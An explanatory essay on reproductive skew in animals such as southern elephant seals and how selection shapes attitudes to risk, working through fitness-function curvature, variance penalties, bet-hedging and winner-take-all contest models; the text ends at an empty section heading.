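# Reproductive skew in animals and the evolution of risk-taking

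## Reproductive skew, selection and two meanings of risk

Reproductive skew is the unequal division of offspring among the individuals of one sex, group or population. It is low when all adults have about the same number of young and high when a few individuals are the parents of nearly all the young. In mammals, skew is usually greater among males, because a female can bear only a limited number of young, while a male's total depends largely on how many females he mates with.

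Southern elephant seals are a textbook case of reproductive skew. Each spring the females gather on beaches to give birth and mate again, and the males, which are several times heavier, fight over harems, the groups of females that a single male defends. In *Offspring sex ratio increases with paternal reproductive success*, Allegue, Guinet and colleagues (2024) took skin samples from 74 males at one colony on the Kerguelen Archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean and sampled the pups a year later. Genetic matching identified fathers for 540 of 946 pups. About 20% of the sampled males had sired 80% of those 540. The most successful male had sired 66, and sixteen had sired none. The true skew may be higher or lower than these figures, because 406 pups had no identified father and some of the males that the team could not reach had spent most of their time inside a harem.

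Skew also varies a good deal within the species. On Sea Lion Island in the Falklands, Fabiani, Galimberti and colleagues found that only 28.2% of males fathered any pups, and that harem holders fathered 89.6% of those pups (*Extreme polygyny among southern elephant seals on Sea Lion Island, Falkland Islands*, 2004). At a small colony in the South Shetland Islands, Nichols, Fuchs and colleagues could attribute only seven pups to the most successful male over eight breeding seasons (*Where are the beachmasters?*, 2022). They matched only 31 of 290 pups to a father, although they had sampled nearly all the adult males on the beach, which suggests that many of the mothers conceived elsewhere.

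Skew measured in a single season can also mislead because part of it reflects differences in age. In the closely related northern elephant seal, males mature no earlier than age six, and their reproductive output peaks at ten or eleven, then quickly drops to zero, as Waples (2024) notes in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*. Reproductive success is more equal over lifetimes than within a season if most surviving males eventually breed, but not if a few hold harems for many years.

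Many writers have concluded from figures like these that polygyny, a mating system in which one male has several mates, favours males who take risks. An entry in the Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science (2016) is titled *Greater Polygyny Selects for Greater Risk-Taking*. The argument is roughly that where most males father no offspring, a cautious male who achieves a middling result also fathers none, so he gains nothing by being cautious. A male who takes risks will probably fail too, but he has some chance of fathering many offspring, and his sons inherit his tendency to take risks. The economists Moshe Hoffman and Erez Yoeli, in a passage quoted in a sceptical Nautilus essay, summed up the male's position as "A worthwhile gamble!" In *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) called the idea a "long-standing conjecture"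 and proved that it fails in some of the cases where it looks most obvious.

The argument is plausible, and under some conditions it is right. But it leaves unclear what "risk" means and how success in a contest turns into offspring.

### Spread and danger

In everyday speech, a risk is a chance of harm. Decision theorists and economists usually use the word to mean how widely the possible outcomes of a choice spread around their average. In *The two faces of risk*, Autzen (2023) gives the example of two bets on a fair coin, one for 1 euro and one for 100. Both have an average payoff of zero, but the 100-euro bet is riskier because its outcomes lie further apart. From here on, *risk* means spread in the possible payoffs of a choice, and *danger* means a chance of injury or death.

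Popular accounts tend not to separate the two meanings of risk. Stewart-Williams's *Why Men Take More Risks* lists men's greater share of workplace deaths, car crashes and lightning strikes alongside their greater readiness to gamble away their savings. The gambler has chosen a wider spread of outcomes. A man struck by lightning was, by Stewart-Williams's own explanation, probably working outdoors, and he may have taken the job because it paid better. If so, he accepted danger for a higher average return, and we cannot tell from that choice whether he likes or dislikes spread.

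The same holds for a fighting seal. Suppose that a male who keeps to the edge of the harem can count on fathering two pups in his life, while a male who fights for it has a 70% chance of dying childless and a 30% chance of fathering twenty. Fighting is very dangerous, but it brings six pups on average. A male who is indifferent to spread should fight, and so should one who moderately dislikes it. Fighting would be evidence that he prefers spread only if staying at the edge also brought six pups.

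Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, find that some published animal studies fall short of this standard. In one, dogs and wolves chose between a guaranteed pellet of dry food and a gamble that yielded either a food they liked better or a stone. The wolves took the gamble, but since the prizes differed in kind, the choice doesn't show how wolves rank a fixed amount against a variable one. Houston and Rosenström object in the same way to the claim that chimpanzees are risk-prone because they hunt. Hunting has variable returns, but nobody has shown that a chimpanzee prefers a gamble for meat to a guaranteed amount equal to the gamble's average.

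An option with more spread can be less dangerous. A small bird that would starve overnight on an average day's food is more likely to survive if it chooses the more variable food source (the energy budget rule). Autzen points out that such a bird seeks risk in the sense of spread to avoid risk in the sense of danger.

### From choice to offspring

Selection acts on a choice only if the choice yields a payoff, such as food, rank or mates, that changes how many offspring the animal can expect to leave, and if the tendency to choose that way is heritable. The offspring then carry that tendency into the next generation, where it becomes more common or rarer than before. Allegue and colleagues, for example, assume that boldness and aggressiveness are heritable in elephant seals, but they did not measure this.

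The middle link, which matters most here, is the *fitness function*, the curve w(x) that converts a payoff x into expected offspring. It can be a straight line, so that each extra unit of food or rank adds the same number of offspring, or it can be *concave*, flattening as the payoff rises, or *convex*, getting steeper. More exactly, a concave curve never falls below the line segment joining any two of its points, and a convex curve never rises above it.

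An animal that must choose between a sure payoff of 10 and an even chance of 5 or 15 gets an average payoff of 10 either way. The table shows the offspring each option yields, in arbitrary units, under four different curves relating payoff to offspring.

| Fitness function | Sure 10 | Even chance of 5 or 15 | Which leaves more offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, w(x) = x | 10 | (5 + 15)/2 = 10 | Neither |
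| Square root, w(x) = √x (concave) | 3.16 | (2.24 + 3.87)/2 = 3.05 | The sure payoff |
| Square, w(x) = x² (convex) | 100 | (25 + 225)/2 = 125 | The gamble |
| Threshold, w(x) = 1 from 12 upwards, otherwise 0 | 0 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 | The gamble |

The second and third rows are instances of Jensen's inequality, named after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen. In words: on a curve, the average of the results differs from the result of the average. In symbols, with X for the uncertain payoff and E for the average over its possible values,

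E[w(X)] ≤ w(E[X]) if w is concave, and E[w(X)] ≥ w(E[X]) if w is convex.

On a straight line the two sides are equal. On a curve they differ, because a fall and an equal rise change the number of offspring by different amounts. With the square root, falling from 10 to 5 means 0.93 fewer offspring, while rising from 10 to 15 means only 0.71 more. With the square, the fall means 75 fewer and the rise 125 more.

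The threshold is neither concave nor convex over its whole length, so whether it favours the gamble depends on where the payoffs lie. If every payoff is raised by 4, the choice is between a sure 14, which is worth 1, and an even chance of 9 or 19, which is worth 0.5. More complicated curves can favour a moderate amount of spread. Houston and Rosenström describe a two-step curve on which surviving the night is worth 5 and surviving with enough left over to breed is worth 7. If the steps are at payoffs of 10 and 12, a sure 11 is worth 5, an even chance of 10 or 12 is worth 6, and an even chance of 6 or 16 is worth only 3.5, because the animal dies half the time.

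Suppose half of a large population always takes the gamble, the other half always takes the sure payoff, and offspring copy their parent. On the convex curve, the gamblers leave 125 offspring for every 100 left by the cautious type. They make up 125/225, or about 56%, of the next generation and about 90% after ten generations. On the square-root curve, the cautious type leaves more offspring than the gamblers, but only 3.5% more per generation.

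None of these calculations includes the amount of skew. Where a few males father most of the young, the fitness function may often be convex, but skew alone does not establish that it is, although the popular argument assumes it must be. In a group of ten males, one might father every pup. If he is whichever male has the highest rank, expected offspring rise steeply near the top, and a male may gain by gambling on rank. If he is whichever male happened to be standing where the females came ashore, the skew is just as extreme, but the curve relating rank to offspring is flat, so gambling on rank gains a male nothing.

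### What "risk-averse" means for an animal

Biologists infer an animal's attitude to risk from its choices between a fixed and a variable option with the same average payoff. An animal that prefers the fixed option is *risk-averse*, one that prefers the variable option is *risk-prone*, and one with no preference is *risk-neutral*. The strength of the preference can be measured by the gamble's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that the animal values equally. For the even chance of 5 or 15, this is about 9.3 on the square-root curve and about 11.2 on the square curve. An animal with the square-root curve would therefore give up about 0.7 units of average payoff to avoid the variation, much as a householder pays an insurer more than the expected loss.

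These words don't describe what the animal feels. Autzen distinguishes two ways of understanding preferences in economics. In the first, a person's utilities (the numbers that express how much each outcome is worth to them) are facts about the person's mind. In the second, they only summarize what the person chooses. Fitness is not a mental state, so only the second reading could apply to biology. Economists also mostly take attitudes to risk as given and work out what follows for markets, whereas biologists try to derive those attitudes from survival and reproduction. Such a derivation also yields a utility function, but, as Houston and Rosenström stress, the reverse does not hold, because a utility function can fit an animal's choices without having any connection to the offspring it leaves.

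Some philosophers and economists use "risk aversion" to mean more than the curvature of utility. In standard expected utility theory, that curvature accounts for a person's whole attitude to risk. Someone who turns down a fair bet does so because the money they might lose is worth more to them than the money they might win. Rank-dependent theories also allow for an aversion to spread itself. A person can give the better outcome less weight than its probability, even when every extra unit is worth the same to them. For example, they might give the 15 a weight of one quarter instead of one half, and so value the gamble at 5 + ¼ × 10 = 7.5.

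An animal that maximises expected offspring has no extra aversion to uncertainty itself. If its number of offspring is the square root of the food it gets, it is indifferent between a sure 9 units of food and an even chance of 4 or 16, because 9 units bring 3 offspring and the gamble brings 2 or 4. The gamble averages 10 units, so the animal is risk-averse in food but risk-neutral in offspring. An animal that also gave less weight to the better outcome in offspring would turn down gambles that raise its average number of young. Where luck affects each individual separately, its lineage would shrink relative to one that accepted those gambles. A finding that a bird is risk-averse for seeds is therefore consistent with the bird maximising expected fitness, and does not show that it dislikes uncertainty for its own sake.

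### What the inference depends on

Strong skew alone therefore does not determine whether selection favours gamblers. That also depends on the curvature of the fitness function, particularly over the range of payoffs that the animals can actually reach, and on whether the risk is individual or shared. When each gambler has its own luck, good and bad results average out among the many carriers of the strategy, as in the calculation above. A drought that hits all the carriers at once prevents this averaging within that generation.

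The number of competitors matters because a male usually has to beat particular rivals. Dekel and Scotchmer show that in small groups, selection can favor the less variable option even when the winner takes everything.

The effect of risk also depends on how many times an animal gambles in its lifetime. An animal that takes the even chance of 5 or 15 once ends up 50% above or below the average. If it takes the same gamble a hundred times, with independent luck each time, its total will typically fall within about 5% of the average, and most curves are nearly straight over so narrow a range. Small daily gambles on food may therefore matter much less to selection than a single fight for a harem.

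Finally, how much an animal loses by failing depends on its own circumstances. A male northern elephant seal that dies in a fight at seven loses the years in which males father most of their pups, while a male that dies at thirteen has probably already lived through them.

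## How selection treats variance in the number of offspring

When the fitness function is a straight line, gamblers and cautious types with the same average payoff do equally well, provided that the population is very large and each carrier's luck is independent of the others'. If the population is smaller or carriers share their luck, the type with the more variable number of offspring usually does worse. Selection therefore does not favor extreme differences in offspring number for their own sake. If a seal gains by gambling, the gain normally has to come from the earlier step in which rank or food turns into expected offspring.

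### Why variance has a cost

Evolution is a change in different types' shares of a population, and a type's share is a concave function of the number of young it leaves. Suppose that types A and B each make up half of a population, and that B's carriers leave 100 young between them. If A's carriers also leave 100, A keeps its 50%. If they leave 150, A's share rises by ten percentage points to 60%, but if they leave 50, it falls by almost seventeen, to 33%. If A's carriers leave 50 young half the time and 150 the other half, they average 100, as many as B's, but A's average share is only 46.7%.

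This happens because A's young compete with one another as well as with B's. In symbols, if q₁ and q₂ are the frequencies of the two types and R₁ and R₂ their average outputs, then

new share of type 1 = q₁R₁ / (q₁R₁ + q₂R₂).

R₁ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so each increase in R₁ also increases the total that the type's output is divided by. Frank (2011) points out in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment* that the curve bends more strongly for a common type than for a rare one. A rare type's offspring hardly change the total, so its share rises almost in proportion to its output.

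In 2007, the geneticist Allen Orr compared selection among types to the choice among gambles made by an investor with a concave utility function. In this comparison, a type's share of the population corresponds to the investor's utility.

### Individual risk

In the 1970s, the population geneticist John Gillespie calculated how much variance in offspring number reduces a genotype's fitness when each carrier's luck is independent. His argument has three steps and is easiest to follow if the average number of offspring in the population is about one.

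1. Let σ² be the variance in the number of offspring that a single carrier leaves. In a population of N individuals, a type with frequency q has qN carriers. If their luck is independent, the variance of their average output is σ²/(qN).
2. Because the type's share is a concave function of its output, this variation costs the type about q times the variance of its average output. The factor q is there because the type's own young make up a fraction q of the competition.
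3. Multiplying the two gives q × σ²/(qN) = σ²/N. The frequency cancels, since a common type has more carriers over which luck can average out, but also a more strongly bent curve.

With μ for the average number of offspring, the result is

effective fitness ≈ μ − σ²/N.

In a hypothetical steady type, half the members leave two offspring and half leave none, so the mean is 1.00 and the variance is 1. In a variable type, slightly more than one member in six leaves six offspring and the rest leave none, so the mean is 1.01 and the variance is about 5. The two types are equally fit when 1 − 1/N = 1.01 − 5/N, which gives a population size of N = 4/0.01 = 400.

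| Population size | Steady type (mean 1.00, variance 1) | Variable type (mean 1.01, variance 5) | Which selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.960 | Steady |
| 400 | 0.9975 | 0.9975 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 1.0095 | Variable |

Lehmann and Balloux (2007), in *Natural Selection on Fecundity Variance in Subdivided Populations*, explain the last row by the law of large numbers. In a large population, an individual's competitors produce a nearly constant total number of offspring, so a mutant needs only a higher mean number of offspring to spread.

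The penalty for variance is small even when outcomes are very unequal. The fighting seal in the earlier example, with his 30% chance of twenty pups, averages six pups with a variance of 84, or about 2.3 (84/36) when the mean is rescaled to one. In a closed colony of 200 males, his penalty would be about 1.2% compared with a male who always has exactly six, and an extra 0.07 pups on average would make up for it. The true penalty would be smaller, because when two fighters meet, any pups one loses go to the other, and the total for fighters stays the same.

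Gillespie also found that when two types differ only in variance, the probability that one of them eventually replaces the other does not depend on the size of the population. That seems odd for a cost that shrinks as the population grows. But random changes in frequency shrink too. The average shift towards the steadier type in each generation is proportional to 1/N, and so is the variance of the chance fluctuations around it. A population ten times as large goes through the same contest ten times as slowly, with the same odds. For a steady type with starting frequency p and variance s², against a rival with variance v², the usual diffusion approximation puts the probability of taking over at

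pv² / (pv² + (1 − p)s²).

Suppose two types start in equal numbers and have the same mean number of offspring, but variances of 1 and 5. The type with the lower variance takes over five times in six, whether the population is 100 or 100,000. In contrast, the effect of a difference in means depends on population size. A 1% advantage is equally strong in any population, but random fluctuations weaken as the population grows, so in a large enough population the higher mean determines which type takes over.

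In simulations, selection for low variance weakens as the population grows. Each agent inherits a number χ (chi) between 0 and 1 and gambles once in its life, winning 1/χ with probability χ and otherwise nothing. Every χ gives an average payoff of 1, but χ = 1 guarantees that payoff, while χ = 0.01 gives a 1% chance of 100. Agents leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and 1% of the offspring mutate to a random χ. Without selection on variance, χ would average 0.5. In populations of 100, it averaged 0.69 after 950 generations, over 1,000 runs. Risk aversion evolved only in populations of fewer than about 1,000, and there was little or no risk aversion among 5,000 or 10,000 agents. It also faded when every agent received a large guaranteed payoff on top of the gamble, or when agents gambled many times in a life, although in small populations it persisted with ten gambles per life.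 Even in populations of 100, strategies varied widely. Some extreme gamblers were always present because of recent luck or mutation, but their lineages did not last. These results assume that agents leave offspring in proportion to payoff, and a winner-take-all rule can give a different result.

Gillespie's formula predicts the direction of selection more reliably than its strength. Shpak (2005), in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number*, judged the formula heuristically accurate but doubted that its definition of effective fitness follows from Gillespie's derivation. In simulated populations of 50, a perfectly safe strategy took over almost exactly as often as expected if its advantage were half what the formula gives.

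A similar effect appears in populations whose size varies. *Exploiting fast-variables to understand population dynamics and evolution* (2017) compares types with high birth and death rates to types with low ones. In a finite population, the type with low rates, which lives longer and has fewer chance births and deaths, invades more easily.

### Small groups inside large populations

Few animals compete with their whole species, so the disadvantage of variance that Gillespie described may matter even though most wild populations number far more than 1,000. Lehmann and Balloux modelled a very large population divided into groups of N adults, with a fraction m of the young moving to other groups. If the young compete for places before they disperse, the disadvantage is proportional to 1/N. If they compete after dispersing, it is proportional to (1 − m)²/N. The square appears because variance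 matters here only when siblings compete in the same group. Two siblings both stay at home with probability (1 − m)², and those that leave scatter over so many groups that they never meet.

For a variance of 1 (with the mean rescaled to one) and groups of 20, the disadvantage is 5% if competition comes before dispersal. If a fifth of the young disperse first, it is 0.64/20, or 3.2%. In a single well-mixed population of 100,000, it would be 0.001%. Local competition can therefore make a negligible disadvantage substantial. Lehmann and Balloux also found that high variance favours more dispersal, up to twice as much in some of their cases, because dispersal spreads the effects of a parent's good or bad luck over many groups. In very small groups, selection depends on the whole shape of the distribution and tends to favour a long upper tail, in which a few parents have exceptionally many offspring.

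Simulated gamblers in 128 groups of 128, more than 16,000 in all, also evolved risk aversion, much as a single small population does. The rate of migration between groups made no difference, because each gambler competed to reproduce only within its current group.

The groups do not have to be separate. In *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations*, Overton and Sharkey (2021) model individuals on a network. When one dies at random, its immediate neighbours compete to replace it with their own young, each with a probability proportional to its current fitness. If an individual has only a few neighbours, luck does not average out among them, and individual risk remains a disadvantage however large the network is.

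Overton and Sharkey present this as an explanation for why field biologists had found animals that seemed to guard against individual risk in populations far too large for Gillespie's original formula to account for it. A female sierra dome spider, for instance, mates first with the winner of a fight among her suitors and then with other males at random. If the winner is always the better father, the extra matings lower her average success, but they protect her when all the males in the fight happened to be weak.

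For a male elephant seal, the relevant number is therefore closer to the number of males on his own beach than to the number in the species. But his beach would need to have very few males for the disadvantage of variance to outweigh even a modest gain in the average number of pups.

### Shared risk and the geometric mean

When individuals share a risk, as when one flaw disables all the copies of an AI model, a larger population doesn't help, because the individuals' fates within a generation aren't independent and so don't average out. Good and bad luck can offset each other only across generations, and growth multiplies from one generation to the next.

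Frank gives a minimal example. A parent has two offspring, each of which has two, which makes four grandchildren. Another parent has three offspring, each of which has one, which makes three. Both lines average two offspring per generation, but 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. The right average for such a series is the *geometric mean*, the constant factor that would produce the same final total. For growth factors R₁ to Rₙ it is

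G = (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ)^(1/n).

The logarithm of the geometric mean G is the average of the logarithms of the factors. Since the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that G is at most the arithmetic mean μ of the factors. For small fluctuations, G is below μ by about σ²/(2μ), where σ² is the variance of the factors.

The shortfall can turn growth into decline. Suppose a type multiplies by 0.5 in bad generations and by 1.6 in good ones, with equal chances. Its arithmetic mean is 1.05, which looks like growth of 5% per generation. But one bad and one good generation together multiply it by 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, so the geometric mean is √0.8, or about 0.89. After fifty of each, a line that began with a million members would have about fourteen. To end a hundred generations no smaller than it began, the line needs at least sixty good ones, which happens less than 3% of the time. The average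 over all possible histories grows to about 130 times the starting number, but only because of a few extraordinarily lucky histories.

If each carrier tossed its own coin instead, half would do well and half badly in every generation, and a large population would actually grow by 5% each time. Each individual faces the same odds in both cases, but with a shared coin its relatives win and lose along with it.

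A type can benefit from having fewer offspring on average if the number also varies less. Philippi and Seger (1989), in *Hedging one's evolutionary bets, revisited*, trace the name *bet-hedging* for this trade-off to Montgomery Slatkin's commentary on Gillespie's model of variance in offspring number. The name was therefore first applied to individual risk, though the best-known examples now concern shared risk. The standard example is desert annuals, plants that live for one season. Some of their seeds germinate the next season, and the rest stay dormant in the soil.

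The example above shows how this can help a line grow. If one seed in five germinates, with the factors 0.5 and 1.6, and the other four survive dormant in the ground, the line multiplies by 0.9 in a bad year and by 1.12 in a good one. Its arithmetic mean is only 1.01, against 1.05 for a line that germinates all its seed. But over one bad and one good year it multiplies by 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008, so it slowly grows while the other line shrinks. If some dormant seeds died, the advantage of waiting would be smaller.

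Jennifer Gremer and Lawrence Venable found that the desert plant species whose success after germination fluctuates most also keep the largest share of their seed dormant. This correlation fits the account above, but it doesn't show which trait came first. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection leads to evolution towards wider population size* suggests that the causation could be reversed. A large store of seed shelters a species from bad years, so mutations that make its success in the field more variable may then spread.

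Frank warns that the rule "selection maximises the geometric mean" misleads as often as it helps, because it ignores competition between types. Consider a safe type that always multiplies by 1 and a gambling type with a mean of 1.02 and a variance of 0.1, where all gamblers do well or badly together. Because a rare type's share is almost proportional to its output, the variance reduces the gamblers' advantage of 0.02 by about q × 0.1, where q is their frequency. Their expected share therefore rises when they are below 20% of the population and falls when they are above it. In a single population the gamblers still usually dwindle away, because their geometric mean is only about 0.97 and the expected rise comes from a minority of lucky histories. But if the population occupies many patches, each with its own weather and its own competition, the fluctuations average out across patches and the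 gamblers can persist at about 20%.

### Partly shared luck

Individual and shared risk are the two ends of one scale. Frank, following work he published with Slatkin in 1990, places a case on it by the correlation ρ (rho) between the reproductive success of two randomly drawn carriers of the same type. The cost of variance to a type with frequency q is about

q × ρ × σ².

When risk is fully shared, ρ is 1 and variance reduces fitness by qσ². At equal frequencies this reduction is σ²/2, as in the geometric mean approximation. When risk is purely individual, two randomly drawn carriers are correlated only if they are the same individual, which has probability 1/(qN). Substituting this for ρ gives Gillespie's σ²/N.

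In most real cases, luck is neither fully independent nor fully shared among carriers of a type. With a variance of 1 and two equally common types, a correlation of only 0.01 between carriers' offspring numbers lowers a type's effective fitness by 0.005. If their luck were independent, the reduction in a population of a million would be 0.000001, five thousand times smaller. In a large population, then, the variance in individual success matters much less than the extent to which carriers succeed and fail together.

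By the same formula, selection does not always maximise the geometric mean of one individual's prospects. Frank imagines an animal with two ways of getting food. One brings 1.00 units on average and the other 0.98, each with a variance of 0.1 and independent of the other. An animal that relies on the better method has a geometric mean of about 0.95. If it divides its effort 60 to 40, its average falls to 0.992, but its variance nearly halves and its geometric mean rises to 0.966. Selection favours dividing the effort if all the animals of the type do well or badly together, but if their luck is independent and the population is large, it favours relying entirely on the better method, because only the average matters.

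Economists have used the same distinction to explain human attitudes to risk. *The origin of risk aversion* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) presents a model in which selection produces risk aversion when reproductive risk is correlated across individuals, and risk neutrality when it is not. On this view, people should fear a crop failure that ruins the whole village more than an equally likely one that ruins only their own field.

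Despite these disadvantages, selection can still favor gambling where the fitness function is convex. A more variable payoff may raise an animal's average number of offspring, but the added variance in offspring number may put its type at a disadvantage. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) simulates both effects together. Risk-prone strategies evolved in the simulations when the environment was fine-grained, meaning that individuals' fortunes were less correlated. A gamble whose outcome is shared more widely has to add more to the average number of offspring for selection to favor it.

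### When offspring inherit their parents' luck

Selection can directly favour variance in the number of offspring when offspring inherit the outcome of a parent's gamble as well as the tendency to gamble. Heller and Robson (2021), in *Evolution, heritable risk, and skewness loving*, call this heritable risk. For example, a forager who discovers a productive technique by chance may teach it to her children, who then do as well as she did.

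Heller and Robson work in continuous time, with gambles over yearly birth rates instead of growth factors per generation. A population that spends half its time growing at 1% a year and half at 3% grows at 2% overall, whether its members switch together or separately, because growth rates add over time, while growth factors multiply. Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes showed in 2017 that shared risk is no worse than individual risk in this setting, as long as births and deaths do not depend on age. This makes any advantage of heritable risk easy to see.

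In their main example, a gamble gives a birth rate of 5% a year with probability 10%, and otherwise zero. Nobody dies. The average birth rate is 0.5%, and with individual or shared risk the population grows at exactly that rate. Now let newborns take over their parent's current rate, and let each individual draw a new one at random at a rate λ (lambda) per year. The population's long-run growth rate x then satisfies

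x = λ × (0.1 × 0.05) / (λ + x − 0.05).

If people redraw about once a year (λ = 1), x is 0.52%, barely above the gamble's average of 0.5%. If they redraw about once in fifty years (λ = 0.02), x is 3.3%. The tenth who draw the high rate have many children who also have it, and before long about two-thirds of the population has the high rate. These gamblers would eventually outnumber a type with a guaranteed birth rate of 3%, six times the gamble's average.

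The probability of the high rate has little effect on growth. Heller and Robson prove that growth always exceeds the highest rate minus λ, however rare that rate is among the draws. They infer that selection could produce a mixed attitude to risk. If the birth rate is a concave function of consumption, ordinary gambles over consumption do badly, but a gamble with a small chance of a very large gain can still do better than receiving its average for certain. People who buy both insurance and lottery tickets behave similarly, though this doesn't show that their habits arose in this way.

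The advantage also depends on having many families whose luck is independent. Heller and Robson simulated 3,000 agents in 300 family lines. All members of a line shared a birth rate of either 0% or 2%, and the death rate was 1.4%. For an infinite population, their theory predicts growth of 0.014% a year, whereas the same odds would mean a decline of 0.4% a year if the whole population shared each draw. When agents seldom moved between lines, a couple of lucky lines came to contain most of the population. The next bad draw then affected nearly everyone at once, and in the typical run the population died out after a few thousand years. With more movement between lines, growth came close to the prediction.

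Whether the exception applies to a species depends on what young animals receive from their parents. A male elephant seal does not inherit his father's harem, so if the father succeeded because of where the females came ashore, the son gains no advantage from it. In species where the young take over a good territory, a high rank or a feeding technique, the benefits of a rare success can last for generations. A gamble may then be the better choice even if it yields fewer offspring on average than a safer option.

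## When winner-take-all competition favours gamblers

*An Evolutionary Model of Taste for Risk* (Rubin and Paul, 1979) presents an early model of how competition for mates could lead males to gamble. As Collins (2011) explains in *What is the objective?*, Rubin and Paul measure a man's success by the number of mates he has, and each mate requires a certain income. A young man whose income is too low for even one mate loses nothing if it falls further. A steady job may offer him the highest expected income and still leave him single for life, so he does better to take a gamble that could raise his income enough to attract a mate. Once he has a mate, he should avoid risk, because he would need a very large gain to attract a second, while a small loss could make him lose the one he has.

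In *The evolution of attitudes to risk* (1996), the economist Arthur Robson replaced the fixed threshold with a comparison between males. Each female considers what share of a male's wealth she would get, so a male who is much richer than his rivals attracts several mates. According to Dekel and Scotchmer, males in this model choose very risky lotteries if they choose any. Robson cautioned in a footnote to *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) that simple models of this kind seem to exaggerate the difference in risk aversion between the sexes.

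Dekel and Scotchmer consider the extreme case, in which only one male in each group breeds. Whether this favours risk-taking depends on how many rivals a male has to beat, even though the popular argument should be strongest in this case.

### Contests in groups of m

In their main model, an infinitely large population splits at random into groups of m each generation. Every member inherits a lottery from its parent and draws a payoff from it, independently of the others. The member with the highest payoff, with ties broken at random, leaves m offspring, and the others leave none.

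Dekel and Scotchmer call a lottery *favoured* if its carriers win more often than their numbers alone would predict, whatever the mix of types in the group. If k of the m members carry the lottery, and f(k) is the chance that one of those k wins, the condition is

f(k) > k/m for every k from 1 to m − 1.

A favoured lottery provably takes over the population. Its carriers gain on average in every mixed group, and with infinitely many groups the luck averages out.

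A gamble that pays 2.5 with probability 1/3 and 0.25 otherwise has the same average payoff as a sure payoff of 1. In a mixed group, a gambler wins unless all k gamblers draw the low payoff, so f(k) = 1 − (2/3)^k. Dekel and Scotchmer give the result for pairs, and the same formula yields the rest of the table.

| Group size | Chance that a lone gambler wins (proportional share) | Chance that a gambler wins when all but one gamble (proportional share) | Result |
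|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% (50%) | 33% (50%) | The sure payoff takes over |
| 3 | 33% (33%) | 56% (67%) | The sure payoff takes over |
| 4 | 33% (25%) | 70% (75%) | Both persist, with about 72% gamblers |
| 5 | 33% (20%) | 80.2% (80%) | The gamble takes over |
| 10 | 33% (10%) | 97% (90%) | The gamble takes over |

In a pair, a gambler loses two out of three contests against a cautious male. In a group of three, a lone gambler does as well as its cautious rivals, but when two males gamble, both sometimes draw 2.5 and only one of them can win. Caution therefore spreads in groups of three, even though two-thirds of the males leave no offspring.

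In groups of four, gamblers win more than their proportional share when they are rare, but less when they are common. A single cautious male among three gamblers wins whenever all three fail, which happens 30% of the time, more than his proportional share of 25%. In groups of five or more, gamblers win more than their share in every mix, though only barely in groups of five.

The size of the prize does not affect these results, as long as it exceeds 1. If the gamble paid 1.01 a third of the time and nothing otherwise, its average would be about a third of the sure payoff, but the table would be the same. Winner-take-all competition in large groups can therefore favour males who give up most of their average payoff for a chance of coming first. Likewise, a gamble that pays 1,000 one time in a hundred loses to the sure payoff in groups of fewer than 100, despite its large prize, and is favoured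 in every mix only in groups of about 645 or more.

In small groups, it may be impossible to rank lotteries by how well they do. Dekel and Scotchmer add a milder gamble that pays 1.5 with probability 2/3 and otherwise nothing, so it also averages 1. In pairs, it beats the sure payoff two times in three. The sure payoff beats the 2.5 gamble, also two times in three, and the 2.5 gamble beats the milder one five times in nine. Each option tends to lose to one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors, so selection here doesn't consistently favour either more or less risk.

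### Why large groups reward the upper tail

For large groups, Dekel and Scotchmer find that the conjecture about risk-takers is correct in a specific sense. Let A(x) and B(x) be the probabilities that lotteries A and B pay x or less. Lottery A *tail dominates* lottery B if there is a level x* such that

A(x) ≤ B(x) for every x from x* upwards, with A(x*) < B(x*).

In words, A tail dominates B if A is at least as likely as B to yield more than any given high amount, and strictly more likely to yield more than x*. A lottery that tail dominates all available alternatives takes over once groups are large enough, because the winning payoff in a large group almost always lies in the range where that lottery has the advantage. Its performance below that range hardly matters. If one lottery is a more spread-out version of another with the same average, it tail dominates the other.

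The fitness function gives another way to see the effect of group size. Suppose that the payoffs of a male's rivals are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A male with payoff x beats each rival with probability x and all m − 1 of them with probability x^(m−1), so he can expect

w(x) = m × x^(m−1)

offspring. In pairs this is 2x, a straight line, and a male gains nothing by gambling. In groups of five it is 5x⁴, which is strongly convex. A sure payoff of 0.5 then brings 0.31 offspring on average, and an even chance of 0.25 or 0.75 brings 0.80. With a different spread of rival payoffs the curve changes shape, which is why the sure payoff could win in pairs in the earlier example.

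### One contest for the whole population

Dekel and Scotchmer's result in favour of gambling is weaker when all males compete in a single contest. In this version, the population has n members, the winner is the parent of the entire next generation, and each offspring has a small chance of mutating to the other lottery.

One lottery pays 1 or 2 with equal chances, and another pays 0 or 2 with equal chances. The first is never worse, and half the time it is better. In random groups, the first lottery takes over because every generation includes some groups in which nobody draws a 2, and there a payoff of 1 beats a payoff of 0. But when 1,000 males compete in one contest, somebody almost always draws a 2. When that happens, the lower payoffs don't matter, and the winner is a random male among those who drew a 2. The population switches back and forth between the two lotteries and spends about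 half its time with each.

To prevail in a single contest, a lottery needs what Dekel and Scotchmer call strong tail dominance, meaning that its highest possible payoff exceeds its rival's. The 2.5 gamble meets this condition against a sure payoff of 1, but many lotteries that would win in separate groups do not meet it against their rivals.

They attribute the difference to the form of the competition, not to the finite population or the mutations. With many groups, small advantages add up across thousands of contests in each generation, whereas a single contest has only one result. Real species are closer to the model with many groups. Dekel and Scotchmer suggest treating the dominance hierarchies of deer, lions and baboons as winner-take-all games in small groups, and they know of no species in which one male fathers the whole next generation.

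### When more than one male breeds

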